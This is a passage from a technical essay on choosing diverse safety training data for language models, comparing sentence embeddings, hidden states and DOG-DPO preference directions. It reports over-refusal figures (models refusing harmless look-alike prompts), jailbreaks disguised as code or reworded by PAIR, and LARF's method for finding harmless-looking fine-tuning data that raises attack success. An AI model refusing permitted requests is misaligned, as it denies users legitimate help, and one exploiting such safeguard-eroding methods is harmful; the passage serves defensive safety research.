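The opposite error can occur if the rule happens to select B first. A then counts as covered, so the model is trained on a refusal about phishing but no example of a good answer, and it may learn to refuse the whole subject. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 language models and found that models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless prompts that resembled them, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

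Dual-use requests are also concentrated in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. More than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, which includes biological and cyber risks, and most of the dual-use cases were in that group. They also report that most high-risk biology queries are dual-use. These figures depend on intent labels that a reasoning model assigned from the prompt alone. The model leaned towards labelling prompts malicious, so some of the requests it labelled that way were arguably dual-use.

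### What the measurements show

Real encoders show a pattern similar to the toy example's, but less extreme. Kim and colleagues started from *XSTest* (2023), which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimal edits. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. They wrote 50 more unsafe prompts so that every safe prompt had an unsafe counterpart, then measured the cosine similarity of each pair.

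Raw cosines aren't comparable across encoders. Two random prompts had an average cosine of 0.09 in one version of SBERT and 0.72 in the smallest Sentence-T5. Kim and colleagues therefore subtracted each encoder's average for random pairs, $m$, and rescaled:

$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - m}{1 - m}$$

An average random pair now scores 0 and an identical pair 1. The table gives their results for eight of the ten types of pair. Its last column converts each score for text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI encoder, into the distance between the two vectors in an average pair of that type, assuming all vectors have length 1.

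| What differs between the two prompts | Similarity, average of 11 encoders | Similarity, text-embedding-3-large | Distance, text-embedding-3-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical fact or biased opinion | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Safe setting, such as a game, or real life | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Discrimination against a nonsensical or a real group | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Defining a harmful act or committing it | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
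| Private details of a fictional or a real person | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Harmless or harmful target of an action | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Two meanings of one word | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Figurative or literal language | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.05 |
| Random pair of prompts | 0 | 0 | 1.32 |

Every type scores well above 0, so the matched pairs are closer together than random prompts. The random pairs mix safe and unsafe prompts, and in about a quarter of them both are safe. The types that most resemble dual-use requests score near the top. In the history and setting pairs, the subject stays the same and only the purpose changes. For example, both prompts in one pair are about how to steal a car, but only one includes the name of a video game. When a word changes meaning between the two prompts, the subject changes too, and the encoders separate the prompts more easily.

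However, even the history pairs aren't near-duplicates. In text-embedding-3-large, they are about 0.84 apart, while random prompts are 1.32 apart. The ratio is 0.63, compared with 0.1 in the toy example. A coverage rule would ignore the dangerous half only if its radius were at least 0.84. We think a radius that large is plausible when a small budget has to cover a varied pool, since unrelated prompts are far apart. It is less likely in a pool with many prompts on few subjects, where the radius shrinks quickly.

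Fixed similarity thresholds are riskier because raw cosines vary between encoders. The average history pair has a raw cosine of about 0.65 in text-embedding-3-large and 0.91 in the smallest Sentence-T5. A developer who removes duplicates above 0.9 would keep both items in that pair when using text-embedding-3-large, but delete one when using the smallest Sentence-T5.

XSTest's pairs are designed to look alike, so Kim and colleagues also tried a more general set. They asked GPT-4 to turn each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones by changing a small part, then took the safe version closest to the original. Its similarity to the original is relevant to coverage, which also depends on the nearest neighbour. The average similarity ranged from 0.57 for an LLM2vec encoder built on Mistral to 0.73 for supervised SimCSE. GPT-4 sometimes changed more than a few words, for instance by turning a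 question about causing pain into several about relieving it. Stricter edits would probably have produced higher similarities.

Larger encoders might help. Among the Sentence-T5 encoders, similarity between the safe and unsafe versions fell from 0.68 to 0.60 as size grew from 110 million to 4.9 billion parameters. Training on contradictions didn't help in SimCSE, where the supervised version, which had that training, scored 0.73 and the unsupervised one 0.68. Contradictory sentences often share a subject but make different claims, and they needn't differ in intent. All 11 encoders date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The prompts were short and in English, and longer ones may give different results.

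None of these studies selected training data with an embedding and then counted the missing dangerous requests, so they don't show how large the gap is in a real training set. A developer could test this fairly easily by mixing the XSTest pairs into a large pool of ordinary prompts, applying k-center at several budgets, and comparing the number of unsafe prompts it selects with the number in a random draw. The version of XSTest completed by Kim and colleagues has only 250 pairs, but larger matched sets exist. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that a language model rewrote from toxic ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) generated 1,539 test pairs of political requests that share a topic and differ only in intent.

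### Separate categories, mixed intents

There is also evidence in favour of sentence embeddings. Kim and colleagues took the 939 unsafe prompts, which come from the Do-Not-Answer dataset and have labels for 12 types of harm, and checked whether prompts of the same type lie close together. For a prompt $p$ in category $C$ with nearest neighbours $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_k$, they computed the share in the same category:

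$$\text{CS}(p, k) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\hat p_i \in C]$$

They set $k$ to 10 and averaged over each category to get its *categorical purity*. The largest Sentence-T5 scored highest on average and unsupervised SimCSE lowest. Requests for personal data and requests built on stereotypes clustered well in most encoders, even when they had few words in common. For instance, a question about one colleague's email address was embedded near a question about another's phone number. Disinformation and hate speech clustered poorly, probably because each covers many subjects. A high rank on general embedding benchmarks didn't predict purity, since text-embedding-3-large scored below the smallest Sentence-T5.

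So sentence embeddings can help a developer cover several kinds of harm without a classifier, at least for harms with a narrow subject. But categorical purity doesn't measure how well they capture intent, because every prompt in the test is unsafe. If the toy representation has ten dangerous requests about phishing at topic 0 and ten about stalking at topic 5, then with $k$ no greater than nine, all neighbours come from the right category. Purity is therefore 100% whether the encoder scales intent by 1, by 0.1 or by zero, even though scaling by zero puts each dangerous request at exactly the same point as its harmless counterpart.

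*Reflex-Guard* is weak evidence about whether embeddings capture intent within a topic. Ahmed and colleagues drew 30,568 harmful and harmless prompts from five sources and trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to separate the two. The classifiers caught 95.9% of harmful prompts. But unless the harmless prompts cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, a classifier can get many of the harmless prompts right by recognising dangerous subjects.

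Even a classifier that did separate matched pairs wouldn't show that distances are safe to use. Logistic regression, one of the models Ahmed and colleagues tried, computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and can give any of them a large weight. In the toy example with intent scaled by 0.1, a threshold of 0.05 on the intent coordinate separates A from B, although they are only 0.1 apart. K-center uses no labels, so it can't learn that the small coordinate matters. It sums squared differences over all coordinates, and topic dominates the total.

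### Adding a safety signal to the vector

If the vector contains too little information about intent, a developer can add more. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that chooses a system prompt for each incoming query. They argue that prompts with similar meanings can differ in safety, so they append a second vector to the sentence embedding, taken from the hidden states of a small safety model with 0.6 billion parameters. On the XSTest pairs, the combined vector separated safe from unsafe prompts better than the sentence embedding alone, as measured by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one. This is encouraging, but AUC measures how well a classifier can separate the prompts, while a coverage rule depends on distances between vectors.

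The effect on similarity depends on the weight of the second part. If both parts have length 1 and the developer multiplies the safety part by $\alpha$, the cosine of the combined vectors is

$$\frac{s_{\text{topic}} + \alpha^2 s_{\text{safety}}}{1 + \alpha^2}$$

Suppose a harmless and a dangerous phishing question have a topic similarity of 0.9 and a safety similarity of 0.1. Their combined similarity is 0.5 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.26 with $\alpha = 2$. But the larger weight also makes dangerous requests on unrelated subjects look more alike. If two such requests have a topic similarity of 0.1 and a safety similarity of 0.9, their combined similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.74, so the rule becomes more likely to treat different harms as repeats.

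A developer selecting data could avoid choosing $\alpha$ by borrowing an idea from Zhang and colleagues' routing method, which shares what it learns between two groups of queries only if the groups look alike in both the usefulness and the safety of their responses. The developer would count an item as covered only if a selected item is close to it in both topic and the safety part, so high topic similarity could not make up for a difference in safety.

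The safety model can miss harmful requests too. It learned from labelled examples, so it may give a request involving a new kind of harm the same safety vector as an ordinary question. Some dual-use requests also contain no sign of intent for any encoder to detect.

Training an encoder on matched pairs would address the cause of the problem. If every batch contained the dangerous counterpart of a harmless text as an example to push away, the loss would stay high until the vectors reflected intent, as in the calculation with 0.31. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution with a model's hidden states by including harmless prompts on sensitive topics, so that the extracted structure wouldn't reflect topic alone.

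Some encoders accept a written instruction with the text, so a developer could ask for similarity of purpose instead of subject. The encoder in *Reflex-Guard* takes only a fixed prefix, "query:", which is unrelated to purpose. None of the studies in this section tests whether an instruction about purpose moves matched pairs apart, so a developer should check this on pairs like those in XSTest before relying on it.

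### Embedding the response as well

A good model answers a harmless request about phishing and declines a dangerous one, though the two may look alike. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the responses are easier to tell apart than the requests. The study plotted, in two dimensions, the embeddings of 1,024 responses from one model to each of three safety-critical prompts. Safe and unsafe responses formed clear clusters for two of the prompts and overlapped more for the third. Since all the responses in a plot answer the same prompt, the prompt's subject can't explain the separation. However, the embeddings were a language model's averaged hidden states, and three plots are weak evidence of how a sentence encoder would behave.

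For dual-use requests, it may also be better to look for harm in the response than in the request. Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts that ask for exactly the same information, one worded slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other. An encoder that put these prompts close together would arguably be right, because a full answer to either does the same damage.

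Yuan and colleagues changed the training to match this view. They give each response the reward $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$, so it gets no reward. The model can therefore give general guidance on a dual-use request and leave out the operational details. In a controlled comparison, this training produced safer responses to dual-use prompts than refusal training did, and about equally safe responses to clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. The result concerns training, not data selection, but it suggests that a prompt alone often doesn't determine what the model should avoid.

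Stock refusals can make unrelated dangerous requests look similar when prompt and response are embedded together. Suppose a developer gives both parts equal weight. A harmless phishing question with an answer and its dangerous counterpart with a refusal might have a prompt similarity of 0.9 and a response similarity of 0.2, which average 0.55. Two dangerous requests on unrelated subjects might have a prompt similarity of 0.1, but if the refusals use nearly the same words, their response similarity could be 0.9. The average would then be 0.5, almost as high as for the two phishing requests. Refusals that discuss the particular request would reduce this effect.

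Before labelling, the only responses the developer can embed are the model's own. A model with little safety training may answer both requests in a pair the same way, so their joint vectors stay close even though the model still has to learn to tell the requests apart. The vectors also change whenever the developer retrains the model, because its responses change, so they lose the stability that was one of their main advantages.

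### Selecting both halves of a pair

A developer can link each dangerous request to a harmless counterpart and select the two together, instead of repairing the distance. K-center then runs on one vector per pair, such as the dangerous request's, and each pick adds two items. Deduplication has to skip linked items, or it will break up the pairs. A budget of 1,000 items covers 500 pairs, so the method loses some variety of subject in exchange for examples on both sides of the boundary.

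Most pools don't come with such links, so someone has to create the counterparts. Cui and colleagues generated 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, removed duplicates, and had a language model rewrite each remaining prompt as five harmless versions. Three other models then voted on whether each version was safe. In a check against expert labels, the vote accepted 16% of the toxic prompts as safe. If 10% of the candidates were toxic, which Cui and colleagues consider an overestimate, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic. That's a low rate for a benchmark, but in training data each error teaches the model to answer a request it should refuse, so people should check the counterparts of the most severe requests.

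Generated pairs may also differ in something other than intent. *The Safety Operator* adds generated pairs to those from JailbreakBench. Its rules require the two halves of a pair to share sensitive keywords and forbid phrases about protection in the harmless half. But the harmful halves are direct requests for instructions, while about 150 of the harmless ones have an educational or analytical framing and at most four are practical. A model could learn from such pairs that an educational tone is safe. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers who disguise a malicious goal as coursework or security research. Some pairs should therefore combine a harmless practical request with a harmful request that has an academic framing.

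López-Ávila and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that including both halves matters. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation and still answer ordinary political questions. A version trained only on refusals of harmful political prompts refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before training. In a separate comparison, they added 4,986 harmless counterparts to the training data and tested the resulting model on the 1,539 held-out pairs.

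| | Without harmless counterparts | With harmless counterparts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals of harmless halves (wrong) | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Refusals of harmful halves (right) | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The counterparts were additional data, so part of the improvement may come from having more harmless examples of any kind. The test pairs also came from the same generator as the training pairs, though from different source prompts. The results cover one topic and mainly one model. Still, they show how a model can behave when its training data lack the harmless side of a boundary, which is one of the two gaps that a topic-driven coverage rule can create. The study didn't test the opposite gap, where the dangerous side is missing.

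The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Many developers would accept that trade-off for political persuasion but might not for requests about weapons, where they could select extra dangerous examples to make up for the loss.

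## Differences between the model's hidden states

The model being trained has to answer one question about phishing and refuse another, so its activations may separate requests that a sentence encoder places close together. Reading them takes one forward pass per item. But each item produces thousands of hidden states, which the developer has to reduce to one vector before measuring distances. Depending on how they do this, a set that measures as diverse may cover many kinds of harm or mostly variations in how the model refuses. Hidden states also change whenever the developer retrains the model.

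### From thousands of vectors to one

A language model keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds to it:

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_t) + \text{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and the MLP term is the output of a small feed-forward network. A 200-token item in a 32-layer model has 6,400 hidden states.

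The developer chooses a layer, then either keeps one token's state or combines the states of several. The last token is a common choice because attention lets its state draw on the whole text. Averaging gives every token the same weight, which dilutes signals active in only a few tokens, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains. Taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens preserves those signals but is more sensitive to outliers.

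Averaging over the prompt is risky for matched pairs. Attention only looks backwards, so two prompts have identical states up to the first word where they differ. If two prompts of $n$ tokens differ only in the last one, their averages differ by

$$\bar h - \bar h' = \frac{h_n - h_n'}{n}$$

If two 20-token prompts differ only in their last token, their averaged vectors are a twentieth as far apart as their last-token vectors. XSTest's questions about killing a Python process and killing a person come close to this case. Unrelated prompts differ at almost every token, so averaging should shrink the distance between them much less.

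Test results conflict on whether the last token's hidden state or the average works better, and none of the tests involved selecting safety data. *Silence the Judge* (2026) used hidden states to score a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the last token gave 82.3% accuracy and the average gave 79.5%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) used hidden states to find the faulty step in an agent's work, and the average did better, with 39.2% against 29.1% on one test. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), the two options differed by at most 0.015 in F1 score, and each did better on one dataset.

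The study of agents suggests that a final token's state mostly reflects what comes next. If that is also true of prompts, the final state of a dangerous prompt may mostly reflect the coming refusal.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few fixed markers after the user's instruction to mark the start of the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden state at the last token of the instruction with the hidden state at the last marker. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction.

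Removing the markers lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

They then computed one average state for harmful prompts that the model refused and another for harmless prompts that it accepted, and checked which average the prompts it had misjudged were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful prompts that the model had wrongly accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless prompts that it had wrongly refused were mostly closer to the harmless one. At the last marker, the wrongly accepted prompts were mostly closer to the harmless average and the wrongly refused ones to the harmful average, though in Llama 2 this held only in the later layers. So states at the last instruction token mainly group prompts by harmfulness, and states at the last marker mainly group them by whether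 the model refuses. Of the neighbouring positions they tried, only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models.

There is also causal evidence. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction, and made a refusal direction in the same way at the last marker. They then asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the states of a harmless prompt tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

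If a developer runs k-center on the states at the last marker, a request for insults and a request for a nerve agent may lie close together because the model refuses both, so selecting the first can cover the second. A harmful request that the model wrongly accepts lies near harmless ones, so a question about recipes might cover it. This is bad because the model most needs training on the requests it wrongly accepts. The last instruction token looks like a better place to measure the diversity of harms.

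The two positions also differ in how well they separate one harm from another. For each category in CatQA, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.60 with those of the other categories, while its refusal direction averaged 0.89. If every pair of CatQA's 11 categories were this similar, the directions would have a Vendi Score of 4.4 at the last instruction token and 1.7 at the last marker.

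Some categories still overlap at the better position. When Zhao and colleagues used harmfulness directions in reverse to make the model call hateful prompts harmless, the direction from the same category worked on 100% of prompts and the one from political campaigning on 32%. But the direction from adult content also worked on 100%. These directions are averages over many prompts, so single prompts will be noisier. (A sparse autoencoder, which splits a state into separate features, is another way to look for finer differences.)

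Disguised requests are a problem at both positions. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) projected successful jailbreaks onto the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful requests written as code lay close to harmless prompts along both directions. Requests reworded by PAIR, an automated attack, fell on the harmless side of the harmfulness direction. A developer selecting data by prompt states could therefore miss both kinds of request.

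When Chua and colleagues instead averaged the hidden states of the first 32 response tokens, the reworded requests grouped with ordinary harmful ones. The code requests also moved away from the harmless ones, but not as far as the reworded requests did. So a developer who worries about disguised requests probably has to sample a response to each candidate, which takes much more compute than a forward pass over the prompt.

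It isn't clear how far this generalises. Chua and colleagues studied five model families and found that the separation between harmfulness and refusal in the prompt varied, with Mistral and Qwen among the least separated. But they also report a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.17 between Qwen's harmfulness and refusal directions in most layers, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Developers can check the separation in their own model with a few hundred labelled prompts.

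### The choice of layer

The choice of layer also matters. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and clearly separate by layer 27.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, chose a layer by testing which one most affects refusals. Their method, LARF, looks for harmless-looking fine-tuning data that would weaken a model's safeguards. They took 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time, and multiplied the weights of one layer by $1+\alpha$ and then by $1-\alpha$. If $c_l^+$ and $c_l^-$ are the numbers of refusals in the two cases, the layer's sensitivity is

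$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\, 0.2\}} \frac{c_l^+(\alpha) - c_l^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama 3 and 3.1, the 16th in Mistral, the 18th in Qwen2.5, the 21st in Phi-3-mini and the 25th in Qwen2. So a layer number can't be carried over from one model to another, even within the Qwen family.

LARF then takes the hidden state at the final token of each prompt-response pair. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between that state and the average state for 100 harmful prompts with harmful answers, minus its cosine similarity to the average for the same prompts with refusals. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring items in Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised the model's attack success rate on the HarmBench test from 3.5% to 39%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random items raised it to 18.5%, and fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring items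 lowered it to zero.

To check the choice of layer, Li and colleagues repeated the selection in Llama 3 using each layer from the 11th to the 31st. The items selected using the 13th layer were the most damaging on all three of their benchmarks, and overlapped relatively little with those selected using other layers.

However, LARF scores items one at a time, and the best layer for that may not be the best for measuring diversity. In Llama 3.1 8B, LARF's layer is next to the one where Chua and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal most alike. Their own criterion for finding layers that keep the two apart gives layers 25 to 28. We think a developer who wants to separate harms shouldn't simply use the layer that most affects refusals.

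LARF's results also show that the final state reflects format. Of the 1,000 items it ranked highest for Llama 3.1, 872 had point-by-point answers, compared with 276 per 1,000 in the whole dataset. Their answers averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138. A diversity rule that used this state could use part of the budget to vary layout.

Many selection methods, including SPARD and DOG-DPO, use the last layer by default. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) found that the last layer was not the best on general embedding tasks and scored 0.08 below the best layer on sentence similarity.

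### DOG-DPO: from a pair to a direction

For preference pairs, a developer can compare the differences between responses instead of the responses themselves. DOG-DPO is the most complete example. Zhang and colleagues run the frozen model on each prompt with each of its two responses, average the last-layer states over the response tokens, and subtract:

$$z_i = h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)$$

where $y_i^+$ is the preferred response and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. They motivate this *preference direction* with the DPO loss, which depends on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. If the reward changes roughly linearly with the hidden state, the gap is about $g^\top z_i$, where $g$ is the reward's gradient. Assuming that nearby pairs share the same $g$, pairs with parallel directions give the model much the same signal, and pairs with perpendicular directions complement each other.

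The next step replaces the thousands of coordinates of $z_i$ with a few dozen. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues subtract the average direction and use principal component analysis to find the 50 directions along which the pairs vary most, which form the columns of a matrix $U_v$. The matrix for the largest dataset is the *anchor basis* $B$. For every other dataset they keep only what the anchor leaves out:

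$$R_v = (I - BB^\top)\,U_v$$

The columns of $R_v$, made perpendicular to each other and scaled to length 1, form the *residual basis* $T_v$. This lets a small dataset about self-harm have its own coordinates, even if the largest dataset hardly varies along them.

They then project $z_i$ onto both bases and square each coordinate. The squared anchor coordinates go into the feature vector $\phi_i$ unchanged. DOG-DPO multiplies the squared residual coordinates by a *typicality weight*

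$$a_i = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - \mu_v)^\top(\Sigma_v + \rho I)^{-1}(r_i - \mu_v)\right)$$

where $r_i = T_v^\top z_i$, $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ are the mean and covariance of these residual coordinates in the dataset, and $\rho$ is a tiny constant. The weight is 1 for a pair at the dataset's mean and falls towards zero away from it. Its purpose is to suppress noisy outliers.

The length of the feature vector, $q_i = \|\phi_i\|$, measures how strong the pair's signal is. It is the item score in the kernel $L_{ij} = q_i q_j K_{ij}$, where $K_{ij}$ is the Gaussian similarity of $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ with width $w$.

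At each step, greedy selection adds the pair with the highest value of $\theta q_i + (1-\theta)\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the increase in $\log\det(L_S + \varepsilon I)$ from adding pair $i$, and $\theta$ is 0.1. A high $q_i$ therefore raises a pair's score both directly and through the determinant.

Zhang and colleagues don't list the width $w$ among their hyperparameters. If $w$ were too small, the method would rank pairs by $q_i$ alone, whatever the value of $\theta$. But with 30,000 pairs, moving $\theta$ from 0 to 1 raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 10.5% to 25.5%, so $w$ was large enough for the diversity term to affect the selection.

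### What DOG-DPO achieved

Zhang and colleagues selected subsets of 10,000 and 30,000 labelled pairs from a pool of 259,000, which combined five safety datasets. They trained two small models with DPO on each subset. Their robustness score is one minus the attack success rate, averaged over four benchmarks of harmful prompts and jailbreaks.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B, 10,000 pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 30,000 pairs | Gemma 3 1B, 10,000 pairs | Gemma 3 1B, 30,000 pairs |
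| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Random | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.679 | 0.692 |
| K-means | 0.907 | 0.898 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| DOG-DPO without the log-determinant | 0.908 | 0.961 | 0.727 | 0.769 |
| DOG-DPO | 0.956 | 0.966 | 0.765 | 0.773 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.744 | 0.744 |

DOG-DPO does much better than random selection in every column. At 10,000 pairs, it also beats k-means and the version without the log-determinant by about four to five points. At 30,000 pairs, its lead over that version almost disappears, perhaps because a larger budget leaves room for repeats.

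That version changes more than one thing, though. It gives each pair two scores, the totals of its anchor and residual coordinates, and selects the pairs that no other pair outscores on both. Ranking by $q_i$ alone ($\theta = 1$) did much worse at the same budget, so the value of the diversity term depends a lot on what replaces it.

Differences of half a point mean little here. Zhang and colleagues list a single random seed and attribute differences of up to 1.5 points in another test to chance. K-means even did slightly worse on Llama with 30,000 pairs than with 10,000.

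The gains don't seem to come from refusing more harmless prompts. The Llama model refused 15.7% of XSTest's safe prompts after DOG-DPO, compared with 16.0% after random selection and 12.8% before training. DOG-DPO also did better on Llama 3.1 8B, but the absolute differences are small. On 200 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 7 times after DOG-DPO, 11 times after k-means and 14 times after random selection.

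These experiments compare selection rules more than representations. The version without the log-determinant uses the same features with a different rule, and k-means changes both the rule and the features. No baseline applies the same greedy log-determinant rule to sentence embeddings, prompt states or harm categories, so the rule might have done equally well on any of them. Zhang and colleagues tried three datasets as the anchor and found little effect on safety, but all three versions used preference directions.

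### Which harms the directions separate

Zhang and colleagues say that DOG-DPO reduces bias between datasets, but they don't report how many pairs it selected from each dataset or for each harm. That matters because the pool is very uneven.

| Dataset | Pairs | Harm categories | Expected in a random 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CValues (English) | 130,575 | At least 10 | 5,040 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,870 | 14 | 2,851 |
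| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 42,484 | 1 (general harmlessness) | 1,640 |
| Egida | 6,410 | 1 (jailbreak defence) | 247 |
| Safer-Instruct | 5,721 | 2 (hate, self-harm) | 221 |

Counting the selected pairs from Safer-Instruct would show whether the residual basis protects a small dataset. The average robustness score is not enough to tell, because it could rise even if selection dropped most of the self-harm examples.

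Preference directions may mostly describe refusals. In a typical safety pair, the preferred response refuses and the rejected one complies, so $z_i$ is the hidden state of a refusal minus that of a harmful answer. Chua and colleagues define the refusal direction in responses as this same difference, averaged over many prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions in prompts are similar across harms. If they are as similar in responses, preference directions will understate the differences between harms.

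In the examples that Zhang and colleagues publish, very different harms can have almost the same coordinate. They label one anchor direction "Refuse fraud / deception", but its strongest pairs include a question about selling drugs, with a projection of 182, and one about deceiving relatives, with 185. Pairs about killing people on a desert island and about joining a criminal organisation both score highly on the direction labelled as manipulation. The examples were chosen to differ in topic, so they exaggerate how mixed the directions are. A residual direction from Egida concerns a jailbreak that hides text in Python print commands, so some of the measured diversity is in format.

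The typicality weight could be a particular problem for rare harms. The table shows what is left of one residual coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, after squaring and weighting.

| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Squared coordinate | Typicality weight | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1.41 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.000004 | 0.0001 |

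A pair five standard deviations from the mean has the largest squared coordinate, but its weighted coordinate is almost zero. Adding coordinates makes this worse, because the average squared distance in the exponent equals the number of residual directions. With ten directions, a pair at the average squared distance has a weight of $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. Zhang and colleagues note that the weight pushes most samples towards zero.

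If a rare harm produces unusual preference directions, the weight would remove the coordinates that make it stand out. This is our inference, as Zhang and colleagues didn't test the method without the weight. A rare harm may instead look typical, or it may stand out in the anchor coordinates, which have no such weight. A developer could test this by selecting pairs with and without the weight and counting those in each harm category. The test would take little extra compute, since everything after the forward passes took under 15 seconds.

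### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

Before labelling, a developer knows a preference direction except for its sign, and much of DOG-DPO doesn't depend on the sign. The derivation that follows is ours, not Zhang and colleagues'.

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses turns $z_i$ into $-z_i$. Suppose the kernel is the plain dot product, $L_{ij} = z_i^\top z_j$. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with $-1$ for each swapped pair and $1$ for the others. The swaps turn $L$ into $DLD$, and since $D^2 = I$,

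$$\det(DLD + \varepsilon I) = \det\big(D(L + \varepsilon I)D\big) = \det(D)^2\det(L + \varepsilon I) = \det(L + \varepsilon I)$$

For example, $z_1 = (1, 0)$ and $z_2 = (1, 1)$ give a determinant of $1 \cdot 2 - 1^2 = 1$ without $\varepsilon$. Replacing $z_2$ with $(-1, -1)$ gives $1 \cdot 2 - (-1)^2 = 1$. Changing signs leaves the determinant of every subset the same, so greedy selection makes the same choices whichever response people prefer. A developer can therefore sample two responses to each prompt, subtract their states in either order, and select pairs before paying annotators.

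DOG-DPO squares the coordinates of each direction before applying a Gaussian kernel, so swapping the two responses in a pair does not change the result. If the kernel used the raw directions, swapping the responses in one of two identical pairs would increase the distance between their vectors from zero to twice the vector's length, and the duplicate would count as new.

| Part of DOG-DPO | Unchanged when responses swap? | Possible repair |
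| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of the largest dataset as anchor | Yes | None needed |
| Principal components after subtracting the average direction | No, because swaps change the average | Don't subtract it |
| Squared coordinates, for fixed bases | Yes | None needed |
| Typicality weight | No, because it uses a mean and covariance that depend on the labels | Measure from zero, or drop the weight |
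| Signal strength, kernel and greedy selection, for fixed features | Yes | None needed |

With both repairs, the method would select the same pairs before and after labelling. Nobody has tested this version, and its selections could differ from those used for the published results.

Related methods already work this way. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a rule that picks the pair that most increases the determinant of a weighted sum of $zz^\top$. This sum also stays the same when $z$ changes sign. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating many responses per prompt, where even four give six possible pairs, and choosing which pairs to label for DPO. But choosing pairs by a rule doesn't guarantee a gain. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with a rule based on the model's uncertainty and reward gaps, and found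 random choice hard to beat.

For safety data, we see two problems with selecting unlabelled directions. The first is that it can miss harms that the model always gets wrong. If the model reliably explains how to make a certain poison, both sampled responses will comply and their states will be similar, so $z_i$ will be short and the rule will tend to skip the pair, even though the model badly needs training on that harm. Taking one of the two responses from a model that refuses more often would help.

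The second problem is that pairs teaching opposite lessons look like duplicates. In a pair about a dangerous phishing request, people prefer the refusal, while in its harmless counterpart they prefer the answer. If the two pairs have similar responses, their preference directions are nearly $z$ and $-z$, so the dot-product determinant is close to zero and the rule will tend to reject whichever pair comes second. DOG-DPO's squared coordinates have the same effect even when the labels are available. Adding the prompt's state at the last instruction token to the features could keep the two pairs apart, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests separate there.

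## Sparse autoencoder features

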